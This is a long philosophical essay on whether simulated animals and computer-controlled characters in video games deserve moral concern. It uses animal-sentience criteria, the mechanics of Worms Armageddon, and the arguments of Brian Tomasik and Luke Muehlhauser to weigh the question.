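# Whether simulated animals in video games deserve moral concern

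## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Many video games contain animals for the player to shoot, hunt, drown or blow up. Whether these animals deserve moral concern depends on what makes a being matter, which is a question for ethics, and on whether a running program could have a mind, which is a question for the philosophy of mind. Most players have never felt a need to ask. In Worms Armageddon, teams of cartoon worms take turns blowing one another up, and Steam, the online shop that sells the game, advertises more than 55 weapons and tools, including an earthquake and a "French Sheep Strike". A player who lobs a grenade at a worm and watches the worm fly into the sea feels no qualm, and would be puzzled if a friend did.

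The player is very probably right about the worm. The reason is less clear, and it matters because it will also apply to other simulated creatures, some of them much more elaborate than the worm.

### Three separate questions

Arguments about killing animals in video games tend to mix up three questions. One is whether a player can wrong the animal itself. Philosophers call a being that people can wrong a moral patient, meaning that it matters morally for its own sake. Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, contrast moral patients with a wheelchair, which matters because of what it does for the person who uses it. Smashing the wheelchair wrongs its owner, but the chair has no interests of its own to take into account. Moral concern for a being means treating its interests as reasons for or against doing something, and such reasons are called direct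 reasons.

A player might also have indirect reasons to leave a game animal alone, even if the animal, like the wheelchair, is not a moral patient. These reasons come from what the player's act expresses, or from its effects on the player, other people or real animals. For example, *You wouldn't hit a dog, so why would you kill one*, an article in the University of Melbourne's magazine Pursuit, suggests that games that depict animals as disposable commodities could reinforce disrespect for real animals, which people already confine in factory farms and ship abroad alive. If games do have that effect, they harm real animals such as pigs and sheep, but the effect doesn't show whether the animals on the screen can feel.

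A separate question is whether people's reactions while playing or watching show that they already have moral concern for the creature. If a player winces when a game dog yelps, that is evidence that the yelp moved the player, but not yet that the player takes the dog's interests as a reason to act. People also cry over film characters who they know never existed. Likewise, a player's enjoyment doesn't prove that the creature is owed no concern, since crowds used to enjoy bear-baiting while the bears were in pain.

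Someone could therefore consistently believe that nobody can wrong a game dog but that a game about torturing dogs is bad for its players. The same person could also find the game unbearable to watch.

### Sentience and moral status

The usual reason for saying that nobody can wrong the worm is that it feels nothing. It supposedly lacks sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them. The philosopher Jonathan Birch uses this definition in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book on humans, animals and machines whose capacity to feel is in doubt, and he separates two parts of it. The first is experience. A child chasing a ball has it, because the run feels like something to the child, but the ball has none. The second is valence, which is the experience's goodness or badness for the one who has it. Birch mentions a speculation that the earliest nerve nets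 produced a raw feeling with no content, like static on a television screen. A creature that felt only this static would have experiences, but it would not be sentient unless the static felt pleasant or unpleasant.

The definition does not require intelligence or the ability to reflect on oneself. A virtual chicken's low intelligence therefore doesn't rule it out, and a computer opponent doesn't qualify just by playing well.

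Sentience is also easy to confuse with nociception, the detection of and response to damage, which can occur without felt pain. When a person touches a hot stove, the hand starts to pull back before the pain arrives. Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021), in *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, describe experiments on severed octopus arms. The arms withdrew from pinches, fresh water and acetic acid, but not from gentle touch or seawater. They evidently detect harm and react to it, but that alone is little reason to think they are in pain. The same caution applies to game creatures, nearly all of which register hits and react to them.

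Sentientism links these ideas to ethics. It holds that a being is a moral patient if and only if it is sentient. Butlin and Lappas give a simple argument that sentience is enough for moral status. Suffering is against the interests of any being that can suffer, and we owe it to such beings to reduce their suffering where we can. Their paper notes that philosophers sometimes call this position orthodoxy. The player who thinks "it feels nothing, so I do it no wrong" relies on the further, more contentious claim that only sentient beings have moral status. Some philosophers dispute that claim, including David Chalmers, who has defended the view that consciousness is enough for moral status even without the capacity to feel good or bad. Chalmers's view gives little support to moral concern for the worm, though, because the reasons for denying that it feels pain are equally reasons for denying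 that it experiences anything.

### Two grounds for "it cannot suffer"

A player who says the worm cannot suffer may mean either of two things. One is that this program lacks the relevant processes. The game's code draws the worm, moves it and calculates how far an explosion throws it, but none of that code does what pain does in an animal. The other is that no simulation could have those processes, because a computer program is the wrong kind of thing to feel anything, however elaborate it is.

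Distinguishing depictions from simulations helps answer the question. A depiction is an image or sound that makes something seem hurt, whatever process produces it, such as a squeal that an actor recorded in a studio. A simulation is a running program that reproduces some of the processes of the thing it models, such as how an injured animal's nerves fire, even if nobody ever draws the animal. Games usually depict animals vividly but simulate few of their processes, perhaps walking and fleeing, so how badly hurt a creature looks is a poor guide to how much of an animal the program reproduces.

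When a player hooks a fish in a video game, the game shows a thrashing animation, and the player says that the fish cannot suffer because there is nothing behind the animation. Suppose researchers then copy a zebrafish's nervous system into software, neuron by neuron, and put the copy in the same game. It thrashes on the hook because its simulated neurons drive its simulated muscles. The player now has to reconsider, because the copy has many of the processes that the first fish lacked. The player may still decide that the copy feels nothing, but will need a new argument. Someone who believes that no simulation could suffer has no reason to reconsider, since the copy is still a simulation.

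If such a copy reproduced the behaviour that counts as evidence of sentience in a real fish, Birch would treat it as a "sentience candidate", his term for a system with a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore. Anyone who rules out simulated suffering altogether would see no more need for precautions with the copy than with the animation.

Much of the disagreement depends on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does within a system, whatever the system is made of. For a functionalist, pain is roughly whatever state is set off by injury, takes over attention, drives the creature to make it stop, and teaches the creature to avoid the cause next time. A functionalist can say with complete confidence that a cartoon worm has no such state, but functionalism gives no reason to say that no program ever will. The computational version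 of the view holds that running the right computations is necessary and sufficient for consciousness. Butlin and Lappas describe this version as mainstream in the philosophy of mind but well short of a consensus. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, for example, argues that only living things can be conscious.

Someone who denies moral concern to simulated animals because the programs are too simple must explain what would be complex enough, and keep checking as games change. There is no need to check if no simulation could deserve concern, but anyone who holds that view must also deny concern to a perfect simulation of a human brain that begs its operators to stop. The example of the simulated worm can't settle which view is right, because both deny it concern.

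Brian Tomasik disagrees with the verdict in Reducing Suffering's *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?*. He suggests that even today's non-player characters (NPCs), which the program controls, have some ethical significance taken together, though he ranks them far from the top of the world's ethical problems.

### What counts as evidence in an animal

If the worm's program is too simple, it should be possible to say what it is missing. Scientists who study animals have worked on a version of this problem for decades, since a crab cannot report its feelings either. In 2021 the British government needed to know whether its animal welfare law should cover decapod crustaceans (crabs, lobsters and their relatives) and cephalopod molluscs (octopuses, squid and cuttlefish). A team that Birch led at the London School of Economics (LSE) reviewed more than 300 studies for it. Birch and colleagues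 assessed each group of animals against eight criteria:

1. The animal has nociceptors, receptors that respond to harmful stimuli such as extreme heat or a break in the skin.
2. It has brain regions that can integrate information from different senses.
3. Nerve pathways connect the nociceptors to those regions.
4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the animal's own neurotransmitters alter its response to harm, in a way that fits the idea that they dull a bad feeling.
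5. It trades off harm against reward, flexibly enough to suggest that it weighs both in a common currency.
6. It guards, rubs or tends a wound, in a way that suggests that it represents where on its body the injury is.
7. It learns to associate harmful stimuli with neutral ones, or learns new ways of avoiding harm. Merely getting used to a stimulus, or becoming more sensitive to it, does not count.
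8. When injured, it seeks pain relief: it learns to dose itself, prefers places where it can get the drug, or puts the drug ahead of needs such as food.

The criteria are worded carefully because an influential list from 1991 had asked only for a response "functionally similar" to a human's, and the reflex that pulls a hand off a stove would pass that test. The 2021 team wanted signs that an animal combines information centrally and acts on it flexibly. The team judged that laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria and that jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any.

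No criterion is conclusive alone, and some are stronger evidence than others. An animal that felt nothing could easily have nociceptors, but seeking pain relief when injured is compelling evidence by itself. As a rule of thumb, the team called the evidence very strong if it had high confidence that an animal met seven or more criteria, strong for five or six, and substantial for three or four. Octopuses met seven and true crabs five. A low score usually meant that little research had been done. In a later update, Schnell et al. found that nautiluses, shelled relatives of the octopus, met one criterion out of eight, and concluded that their sentience remains unknown rather than unlikely. The government accepted the main recommendation and confirmed on 19 November 2021 that it would extend its Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill to all decapods and cephalopods, as LSE's *Octopuses, crabs and lobsters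 to be recognised as sentient beings* (2021) reported.

### Programs written to look hurt

Developers can easily make a video game character appear to meet criteria on this list. An animator can make a wounded wolf limp and lick its flank, and a few lines of code can make an NPC break off a fight and run for a health pack whenever its health drops below a quarter. Running for the health pack looks much like meeting the eighth criterion, which provides the strongest evidence in a crab or an octopus but almost no evidence in an NPC.

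Birch explains why with a project at Imperial College London, where engineers built robotic patients that show human expressions of pain in response to pressure, so that trainee doctors can learn how hard to press. A visitor who didn't know this might be horrified, wrongly believing that the robots were in pain. The robot registers pressure and maps it to a facial expression, and no credible theory holds that this is enough for sentience. A human patient's grimace is good evidence of pain because pain is the best explanation for it, but the robot's grimace is better explained by somebody having programmed it to copy what people in pain do. Birch calls this gaming the criteria, though it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. He compares it to companies that learn which criteria an environmental fund uses and meet them without changing their business.

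The rival explanation, that the signs exist to persuade an observer, mostly doesn't apply to animals. Nobody designed the crab to persuade anyone, and the crab has no idea what observers find persuasive. Birch makes the same point about mice in IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*: a researcher need not wonder whether the mouse has studied what convinces humans and decided to imitate it. Some animals do deceive, as when a plover drags a wing to lure a fox from its nest. But the plover's act is aimed at foxes, and checking how the bird responds to painkillers would expose it. When several unrelated signs appear together in an animal, sentience is a reasonable explanation for all of them, whereas in a game they can reasonably be explained by the designer's choices.

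Discounting the grimace removes a reason for thinking that the robot feels something, but it does not show that the robot feels nothing. Confidence about that comes from knowing how the robot works. Game animals, unlike crabs, can be inspected in the same way, because a programmer can read every line of code that runs between the bullet and the squeal. The copied zebrafish is different because nobody scripted its thrashing, which comes from the same organisation that produces thrashing in the living fish. Birch argues that behaviour in a neuron-by-neuron copy should count for as much as it does in the original animal.

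## The cartoon worms of Worms Armageddon

The British studio Team17 released *Worms Armageddon* for Windows in 1999. Up to six teams of worms fight across a landscape that their explosions gradually destroy. The teams take turns, and a player has limited time each turn to walk a worm around, choose a weapon and attack. According to Team17's manual, a worm dies when it drowns or runs out of energy, the game's usual word for health. The last team with a living worm wins.

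The worms in Worms Armageddon are little like earthworms. They talk, swing on ropes and fire bazookas, and they use other animals as ammunition. A player can release a sheep, let it trot towards the enemy and blow it up with the space bar. The game also has exploding cows, pigeons and moles. The physics adds to the slapstick. According to *Explosion Bias*, a page on the player reference site Worms Knowledge Base, the game places the centre of some explosions lower than it should be, so a weapon that goes off on a worm's head throws the worm into the air.

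The worms' silliness is no evidence either way about whether they suffer, because it comes from how the game depicts them, not from what the program computes. Suppose Team17 replaced the cartoon with lifelike footage of an earthworm writhing on a hook and left the rest of the code alone. Many players would find the game disgusting, but the program would do the same calculations as before. Somebody could also build a faithful simulation of an earthworm's nervous system and use it to move a cartoon worm in a helmet. The case against the worms' suffering therefore has to come from what the program does when a weapon hits one.

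### One hit, step by step

By default, a worm starts with 100 points of energy. Suppose a player throws a grenade at it and it loses 45 points. The manual gives a grenade's maximum damage as 50, and according to the Worms Wiki, a fan encyclopedia of the series, the loss depends on how close the worm is to the explosion. A loss of 45 is plausible for a very good throw, because one player reported in *The damage of the weapons* (2008), a forum discussion about the Worms games, that a grenade on a worm's head usually did about that much.

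The program then does roughly this:

1. It works out the damage from the weapon's maximum and the worm's distance from the blast.
2. It subtracts 45 from 100, and the number above the worm falls to 55.
3. It changes the worm's state, for example from standing to falling, and draws the picture that goes with the new state.
4. It plays a cry from the set of recordings that the worm's team uses.
5. It waits until everything has stopped moving and passes the turn to the next team.

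Another hit of the same strength leaves the worm with 10 points. Worms Knowledge Base notes that worms with less than 30 points breathe desperately. A third hit takes the energy to zero, and the worm speaks a last line, blows itself up and leaves a gravestone. If a blast knocks a worm into the water, the worm dies no matter how much energy it had.

The manual and the players' reference pages support these rules, but the game's source code is not public, so the order of the steps is an inference. So is the claim that nothing else important happens between the explosion and the cry. The inference is fairly safe. Besides the attributes that every object in the game has, Worms Knowledge Base lists a worm's team, name, state, selected weapon, aiming angle and health, plus whether it is in "God mode" and whether it is anchored in place. These attributes, the worm's position and the rules for moving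 it seem enough to explain everything a worm visibly does without any hidden process.

The cry is especially easy to separate from the rest. The Cutting Room Floor's *Worms Armageddon (Windows)*, a catalogue of unused material in the game's files, lists a recording named "Ouch.wav". The console versions use it, but the Windows game never does, although it plays many similar sounds when worms get hurt. Players can also supply their own recordings. The game developer Ozan Drøsdal recalls on GamesIndustry.biz that he once made a voice pack in which the worms said his name instead of "Yes, sir". Replacing every yelp with a giggle would not have changed the 45 points of damage a worm takes from a grenade.

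### The drawn worm and the living earthworm

The cartoon worm meets none of the eight criteria that Birch's team applied to crabs and octopuses. It has no nociceptors, because the program calculates the damage and the worm has nothing to detect. It has no brain regions, and so no pathways to them. A health crate doesn't count as a painkiller, because it restores the lost points, whereas a painkiller dulls the response to an injury that is still there. The worm can't tend a wound, because its energy is a single total for the whole body and no particular part is injured.

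The worm does not learn from harm either. The quick-start mode gets easier or harder from one game to the next, but this depends on how well the player did. The computer-controlled teams come closest to weighing harm against reward. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written site and not a strong source, they go to extreme lengths to avoid hurting a teammate, even when the shot would also kill the last enemy. However, a fixed rule in the code would produce this behavior, and the criterion requires flexible trade-offs.

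A low score means little for an animal that few people have studied, such as the nautilus. The cartoon worm's score of zero means more, because people know, at least in outline, what produces each of its reactions, and none of it resembles the processing that the criteria are meant to detect.

A living earthworm is much harder to judge. It writhes on a fishing hook, but that could be nociception without pain. Birch's team did not assess earthworms, and biologists have studied pain much less in annelids, the group that contains earthworms and leeches, than in crabs.

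There is some evidence, though. Leeches have nerve cells that respond to pinching, heat and acid, which meets the first criterion, and an earthworm has a small brain at its front end, joined to a nerve cord that runs the length of its body. Earthworms can also learn to avoid harm. In 1912 the American psychologist Robert Yerkes reported training one in a T-shaped maze, with an electric shock in one arm and a dark, damp refuge at the end of the other. After many trials the worm usually took the safe arm. This seems to meet the criterion about learning, but the worm kept the habit after Yerkes cut off the segments containing its brain, so the learning can't have depended on central processing in the brain, which the criteria about brain regions are meant to detect.

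Chemistry doesn't settle the question either. Earthworms' nervous systems contain substances that resemble the human body's own pain-dulling opioids. *A History of Pain Studies*, a 2025 review, reports that Fiorito, writing in 1986, thought the role of opioids in invertebrates pointed to "some pain system", although he found the evidence as a whole inconclusive. But the criterion requires that such substances affect how the animal responds to harm, not just that they are present.

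The most useful experiments would look for behaviour that a reflex can't easily explain. *Animal sentience*, a 2022 review, describes trout that rubbed their lips on the walls and floor of the tank after researchers injected them with acetic acid. Fish exposed to harmful stimuli also ate less. There is little or no comparable evidence that earthworms tend wounds or seek pain relief.

Some biologists have taken such gaps as a reason to say no. Eisemann and colleagues concluded in 1984 that pain was highly unlikely in any invertebrate, with the possible exception of cephalopods, though they admitted that nobody could give a conclusive answer. The findings of Birch's team count against that judgement for crabs. It may still be right about earthworms, but the evidence so far would put them near the nautilus, with perhaps one or two criteria met and most of the research still to be done. An angler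 therefore has a reason to hesitate that a player of Worms Armageddon lacks, even though the cartoon worm reacts far more dramatically to dying.

### Whether losing health harms the worm

Tomasik argues on Reducing Suffering that a game character's death is different from a death on stage. The sword that seems to go through an actor's chest really goes under his armpit, and the actor who cries out is not in agony, so an audience that knew all the facts would see nothing bad in the scene. Tomasik accepts that game characters' screams are also mostly a facade, because nothing inside the character works out why it should scream. But he argues that the characters really do lose health, recoil and die.

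He is right that the worm isn't acting. Unlike an actor, it has no life apart from the role, so there is no unhurt worm behind the one that explodes. Losing health also has consequences inside the game, since a worm with 55 points will die in a blast that a worm with 100 would survive.

But it doesn't follow that the loss is bad for the worm. "Health" here is the name of a number, and numbers go down in many games without hurting anything. When a football team concedes a goal, the goal is real and may upset the players, but it doesn't harm the scoreboard. To show that losing 45 points harms the worm, Tomasik would need to show that the worm has interests and that losing points affects those interests.

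The Scales of Justice, a weapon that evens out the energy of all the teams, can take points from a worm on a leading team without any explosion. The manual says that it "does no damage" and simply redistributes energy. If a drop in energy from 100 to 55 were an injury in itself, causing that drop with the Scales would injure a worm as badly as the grenade did. If the grenade is worse, it must be because of the worm's cry, its recoil or its flight through the air. The cry and the recoil are display, and a blast can also throw a mine through the air.

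Tomasik reasonably replies that pain in an animal also consists of simple physical events, and that a neuron firing is no more obviously bad than a number falling. These events matter because of what they do together, as functionalists also argue, so a falling number could be part of something that matters. If low energy made a worm drop its other goals, search for safety and treat grenades differently for the rest of the match, it would have some of the effects that pain has in an animal. In Worms Armageddon it has hardly any of them. The game displays the number above the worm, makes the worm gasp when it is low and removes the worm when it reaches zero. Tomasik says that game characters lack so much of what injury involves for an animal that no single act of hurting one is very serious. For these worms, the more natural conclusion is that losing energy harms nobody, except perhaps the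 player, who is now less likely to win.

### Who moves the worm

Someone setting up a team chooses "human" or "computer" control, and the choice might seem to matter morally. When a person controls a worm, the person does the planning. Tomasik suggests that such a character may have no more significance of its own than a spoon or a shovel, because the player's mind already accounts for any goals it seems to have. Under computer control, the planning happens in the program, and someone might wonder whether the program wants the worm to live.

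In this game, the difference between a worm controlled by a person and one controlled by the computer disappears when the worm is hit. The teams take turns, and a worm can't act during another team's turn, so it isn't carrying out anyone's plan when an enemy's grenade lands. The program subtracts the points, changes the picture and plays the cry, apparently by the same steps for both kinds of worm. Tomasik allows that a player's character might count for a little extra because of automatic reactions like these. If so, both kinds of worm would count for the same small amount extra.

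Before and after the hit, only the computer-controlled team has code that chooses where to move and what to fire. But that code plays for the whole team, as a chess program plays for all its pieces and will sacrifice a pawn to win. If anything in Worms Armageddon had a stake in the outcome, it would more plausibly be this code than the worm, though the code is not a strong candidate. According to The Cutting Room Floor, some missions give computer-controlled worms weapons that the code was not programmed to use, so the worms never fire them.

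### Live play, replays and films

After a shot, the player can press a key to replay it, in slow motion if desired. Players also post videos of whole matches online. Tomasik thinks a video of a game matters less than the game itself, because a video only shows stored pictures and doesn't compute how a character should react. For example, playing a video of the grenade doesn't involve subtracting 45 points from a worm's health.

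He suggests a test for the difference. In the live game, the worm would not have recoiled if the player had not thrown the grenade, and it would have flown the other way if the grenade had landed on its other side. The worm in a video flies to the left every time, because there is no way to give it a different blow. Philosophers would call the live worm's behaviour counterfactually robust, meaning that it would have changed suitably if the circumstances had been different.

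The test is a good way to detect a recording, but it can't show that anything suffers. A pinball bumper passes it, because a ball that hits it from a different angle bounces off in a different direction. It is also doubtful that the ability to respond differently is what makes an injury bad. Imagine that a surgeon has fitted a man with a device that would make his brain respond to a blow anywhere exactly as it does to a blow on the left arm. Someone then hits his left arm, so the device stays off. He could not have reacted differently, yet his arm surely hurts as much as it would have without the device. A varied response is better understood as evidence that some process is producing the reaction, and that process may or may not involve feeling.

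Since an update in 2004, Worms Armageddon has recorded every match as data rather than film. Worms Knowledge Base's *Replay file* explains that each recording contains the map, the settings, the starting value for random events and the players' key presses. To show the match again, the program apparently has to play it again. Warzone 2100's *New Feature Spotlight* describes this method in another strategy game, which starts from the saved settings, processes the saved inputs in order and so simulates the entire match once more. The file format suggests that Worms Armageddon works the same way, and a small experiment supports this inference. In *wagame Format*, on a players' forum, Squiddle (2006) reported changing only the terrain in a replay file, which still seemed to work.

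A replay of this kind can look identical to a video of the match, but during the replay the program calculates the blast and subtracts the 45 points again. If somebody edited the replay file to move the grenade, the worm would fly somewhere else. Anyone who believes that the original hit was slightly bad for the worm because of what the program computed should therefore believe that watching the replay ten times is bad for it ten times over, while watching the video adds no harm. People who find this absurd have a reason to doubt that the original hit was bad for the worm, though Tomasik could accept the result and reply that the amounts are tiny.

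He is less sure about ordinary films. He wonders whether it could be very slightly wrong to keep playing a film of a person's painful death in an empty room, because the moving pixels vaguely resemble what happened in the person's body. As an objection, he imagines an actor who enjoys faking a painful death, and a film of a real death that happens to match the actor's film pixel for pixel. If replaying a film is bad because it traces a real agony, he asks, which of the two deaths is it tracing?

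The pictures in the two films are the same, so looking at them can't answer that. The films differ only in their history, because one camera filmed a dying person and the other filmed an actor having fun. That history can give people good reasons to treat the films differently. They might refuse to watch the real one out of respect for the dead person, or because showing it would hurt the family. But refusing would not spare the dead person any pain, because that pain ended before anyone watched the film.

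## Brian Tomasik's case for caring slightly about game characters

Tomasik's remarks about health points and films are part of a longer argument. Worms Armageddon is a poor test of that argument because its worms do so little when a weapon hits them. He is mainly interested in enemies that the program controls, since they outnumber the other characters in many games and players hurt them most. Some of these enemies choose targets, plan routes or defend themselves. On the website Reducing Suffering, he argues that anyone who cares about animals has a reason to care about such characters, though only very slightly.

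In 2009, a friend suggested to Tomasik that fairly simple Python scripts might have some moral significance, and he thought this was crazy. He changed his mind as he learned more neuroscience, which convinced him that the brain has no single process that switches feeling on. By early 2014 he was applying this view to games. For him, game characters are a familiar example of the general idea that very simple systems may have a trace of sentience. He doesn't claim that they matter more than other software.

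### The argument

Tomasik does not number his steps, but they run roughly like this:

1. Animals and NPCs both consist of simple physical operations, none of which feels anything by itself.
2. What makes an animal sentient is how such operations work together. They can do this more or less elaborately, so sentience comes in degrees.
3. Some NPCs have crude versions of the processes that make up sentience in animals, such as pursuing goals, monitoring their own condition and avoiding damage.
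4. Those NPCs are therefore sentient to a tiny degree.
5. Anyone who cares about animals because they are sentient therefore has some reason to care very slightly about those NPCs.

Tomasik's first step extends his comparison between a falling health score and a firing neuron to answer the objection that a game character is "only code". He gives a similar answer to people who say that the character's world is fake. When Link, the hero of The Legend of Zelda, walks into a dungeon wall, physical states in the computer's chips stop him as a wall would, though they aren't shaped like one.

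This step is hard to deny for anyone who thinks that minds depend on physical processes. It means that explaining every line of a game rat's code doesn't by itself show that the rat feels nothing. The explanation also has to show that the rat lacks something feeling requires. Scientists once cut open live animals without anaesthetic because they believed that animals were just machines. Tomasik agrees that animals are machines but thinks it doesn't follow that they feel nothing.

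Tomasik claims that sentience comes in degrees, so he can care about game characters while giving them far less weight than humans. He compares human sentience to a boulder and a present-day game character's to a grain of sand.

The claim about crude versions needs evidence from real games, and his examples vary in quality. In Pokémon, an opponent may spend a turn on a move whose only purpose is to reduce the damage it takes later. That is at least a simple form of self-protection. He also cites Revenge of the Titans, in which drones choose a building to attack by calculating a rating:

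rating = cost × (damage ÷ the building's maximum hit points) × two further factors

Hit points are another name for health. Here they belong to the building, so the drone uses them to choose what to destroy rather than to protect itself.

The names of numbers can mislead too, as "health" does in Worms Armageddon. Muehlhauser's *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood* (2017) describes a few lines of Python that keep adding 1 to a number called "my_pain". Renaming the number "my_pleasure" wouldn't change what the computer does, and Muehlhauser has no moral concern at all for this program. Tomasik's case therefore has to rest on what characters do with such numbers.

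### Squirrels, Goombas, Hammer Bros. and a rat

To sort characters by sophistication, Tomasik borrows an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished several ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone who takes the physical stance works from physical facts, as an astronomer does when predicting an orbit. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as an agent with beliefs and desires, and expects it to do what makes sense given them. A person trying to beat a chess computer would take the intentional stance and assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, because tracing the currents in its chips would be impractical.

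The simplest of Tomasik's characters come from Squirrel Eat Squirrel, an exercise in Al Sweigart's book Making Games with Python & Pygame. The program has 396 lines, not counting the Pygame code it uses. The player is a squirrel that eats any smaller squirrel it bumps into, but larger ones hurt it. The other squirrels wander onto the screen and sometimes change direction at random, but they never plan a route, avoid danger or turn to face the player. Tomasik compares the squirrels to bodies in space, where Earth absorbs a small asteroid that hits it but a collision with a bigger planet would blast Earth apart. The physical stance is enough here, because supposing that a squirrel wants to live would not help predict where it will go next.

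A Goomba, the squat brown enemy in Super Mario Bros., walks in one direction until it hits an obstacle, then turns round. Tomasik says a bouncing ball is arguably more complicated, because acceleration and friction affect it. The Goomba looks more like an animal than the ball because it has a face, but its behaviour is no more animal-like.

The same game has Hammer Bros., which turn to face Mario and start to chase him if he waits long enough. The intentional stance becomes useful here, because a player who assumes that the Hammer Bros. know where Mario is and want to hit him can roughly predict what they do. But a rule that compares their position with Mario's would produce the same turn, so a successful prediction is weak evidence that anything in the program resembles wanting.

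The rat in the shooter F.E.A.R. has goals in a more literal sense, because the game uses a planner. A planner takes a description of the situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a series of actions that achieves the goal. Jeff Orkin, whose work the game's planner draws on, described what happens when a soldier, an assassin and a rat all have the same two goals, to kill the enemy and to patrol. The soldier can fire a gun and the assassin can lunge, so the planner finds each of them a way to attack. It finds no way for the rat to kill the enemy, because the rat has no attack, so it falls back on the less important goal and has the rat patrol by walking around.

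The rat can never kill anyone, but Tomasik argues that a desire can matter even if the one who has it cannot fulfil it. He imagines a person who longs to discover the ultimate theory of physics but cannot understand first-grade maths. Her longing surely still counts, but at least in large part because failing makes a difference to her. She is disappointed, keeps returning to the problem, and would give up other things for a chance of solving it. In Orkin's description, the only effect of the rat's failure is that the planner tries the other goal.

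Tomasik tentatively suggests a test for when talk of goals is justified. The test uses minimum description length, an idea from statistics. A model is worth having if it shortens the description of the data by more than it costs to state the model:

length of the model + length of the data described with its help < length of the raw data

He applies it to a moose that wanders until it finds a river and drinks. To use made-up numbers, suppose that a full record of the moose's path takes 10,000 bits. Saying that the moose wants to drink and knows where the river is takes 500 bits, and recording how its path differs from the predicted one takes another 6,000. The total is 6,500 bits, so it is worth describing the moose as wanting something. Describing a randomly wandering squirrel that way would add 500 bits and save none.

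Tomasik doubts that ethics should follow this test exactly. The result may depend on how someone chooses to encode the data, and a complete map of the moose's nerve connections might predict its path better than knowing its desires would. The intentional stance also works well for search engines and companies, though few people pity them. He accepts that anyone who cares about game characters because they pursue goals may have to care slightly about search engines too.

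### The falling stone

The philosopher John Searle thought that this way of reasoning led to absurdity. He distinguished between intrinsic and as-if intentionality, where intentionality means that a mental state is about something, as thirst is about water. A thirsty person has the intrinsic kind. A lawn that a gardener calls thirsty has only the as-if kind, which is a figure of speech. Searle argued that without this distinction, we would have to say that a falling stone wants to reach the centre of the Earth and follows the rule S = ½gt², where S is the distance fallen, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity.

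Tomasik accepts that a stone has desires, a conclusion most people would take as proof that the reasoning had gone wrong. He says that Searle has stated one of Tomasik's own main points. In his view, the goals of people, game characters and stones differ only in degree. He hesitates to extend moral concern to all of physics, though, because he feels he has too many obligations to beings that are more like animals.

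Tomasik may not need to concede that the stone has goals. The formula already predicts its fall, and adding a wish to reach the centre of the Earth doesn't improve the prediction. By the test of description length, then, the stone has no desires, and Tomasik could drop its goals while keeping the rat's. He resists this because he thinks the boundaries between the stances are unclear. For example, it may be easier to say that two electrons want to avoid each other than to work through the equations. But if he did draw a line, some systems would have no goals, and a critic could ask whether the Goomba is one of them.

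Searle's distinction doesn't settle the matter either. Everyone agrees that a person's thirst is intrinsic and a lawn's is only as-if, but the two sides disagree about whether the planning rat's goals are intrinsic or as-if.

### Whether only self-monitoring states are conscious

Critics of the essay have often objected that NPCs lack sophisticated self-monitoring. On some theories, a state is conscious only if the system also keeps track of being in that state. If so, a character could have goals and react to damage without experiencing anything.

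Tomasik admits that this might be right, but he asks why only monitoring should matter. The psychologist Klaus Scherer divides emotion into five components: evaluating what has happened, regulating the body, preparing to act, expressing the reaction, and monitoring the whole process, which Scherer identifies with subjective feeling. Tomasik compares caring only about the monitoring to caring only about the manager of a team. He suspects people favour monitoring because they use their monitoring system to look inward, so they find only what that system can detect.

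He also appeals to split-brain patients, in whom surgery has cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. If only the right half sees an object, the patient says she can't see it, because language depends mostly on the left half. But the hand the right half controls can still reach for the object. It would be strange to conclude that only the talking half is conscious.

This is a good argument against treating the ability to report an experience as necessary for having one. It is a weaker argument for caring about NPCs, because the right half of a human brain may well monitor its own states even though it can't talk about them.

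Muehlhauser describes a sports injury that counts against Tomasik's view. He hurt his ankle during a game and did not notice for about five seconds. He suspects that a video would have shown him favouring the ankle while he was still chasing the ball. During those seconds his body detected damage, adjusted his movements and pursued a goal, but he felt no pain, and he is not sure that he cares about whatever happened before the pain began. He also notes that most human mental processing, some of it quite complex, appears to be unconscious. If he is right, an NPC might have a crude version of a process that involves no feeling even in people.

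Tomasik replies that NPCs monitor themselves in an extremely crude way, for instance by displaying their hit points or screaming. But like the number above a worm, such a display informs the player, and the character need not use it.

### A puzzle-game hero with nociceptors

In an appendix to his report, Muehlhauser uses MESH: Hero to explore how much a programmer would have to add to a game character before it mattered. In this puzzle game, the player guides a Hero across a grid of tiles to an exit. Muehlhauser once wrote code for some of the game's objects, so he has some idea of how it works. When a bomb explodes near the Hero, the program checks whether the Hero has a shield. If not, it removes the Hero and puts a picture of a dead Hero under a gravestone on the same tile. Muehlhauser thinks nothing morally bad has happened.

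The game's enemies resemble Tomasik's examples. A Creeper behaves somewhat like a Goomba but has more options. It tries to move left, then straight ahead, then right, then back. A Worm moves towards the Hero. If the Worm is on tile G5 and the Hero is on E3, it first tries F4, the tile diagonally between them. If something blocks F4, it tries G4 and then F5, and if those are blocked too, it stays where it is. Muehlhauser doesn't regard either enemy as a moral patient.

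He then imagines improving the Hero one feature at a time:

- The Hero plans its own route to the exit.
- It can see only what is in its line of sight, so it has to explore.
- It moves smoothly instead of hopping from tile to tile, and it has a "skin" ten pixels deep that detects contact with other objects.
- One in every hundred skin pixels becomes a nociceptor, and contact there makes the Hero move away.
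- It has 1,000 health points and loses one for each contact with its skin and five for each contact deeper inside.
- Its nociceptors send signals through its body to a brain, which now triggers the movement away.

After each addition, Muehlhauser asks whether the Hero has become a moral patient and answers no. Yet the last version arguably has nociceptors, central processing, mental representations and a simple model of itself. The biologist Victoria Braithwaite used signs like these to argue that fish are conscious. Muehlhauser thinks the exercise shows how vague words such as "goal" and "representation" are until somebody says which programs would satisfy them, but he doesn't claim to have refuted Braithwaite. The Hero lacks much of what Birch's team looked for in crabs, since as described it doesn't learn from injury, tend a wound or seek relief.

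Muehlhauser would start to worry if he could no longer trace what the program was doing. This might happen if a large network had learned to control the Hero through reinforcement learning, adjusting its behaviour over millions of games to gain more of a numerical reward. He would also worry if he could trace everything the program did and found that it closely matched his own experience.

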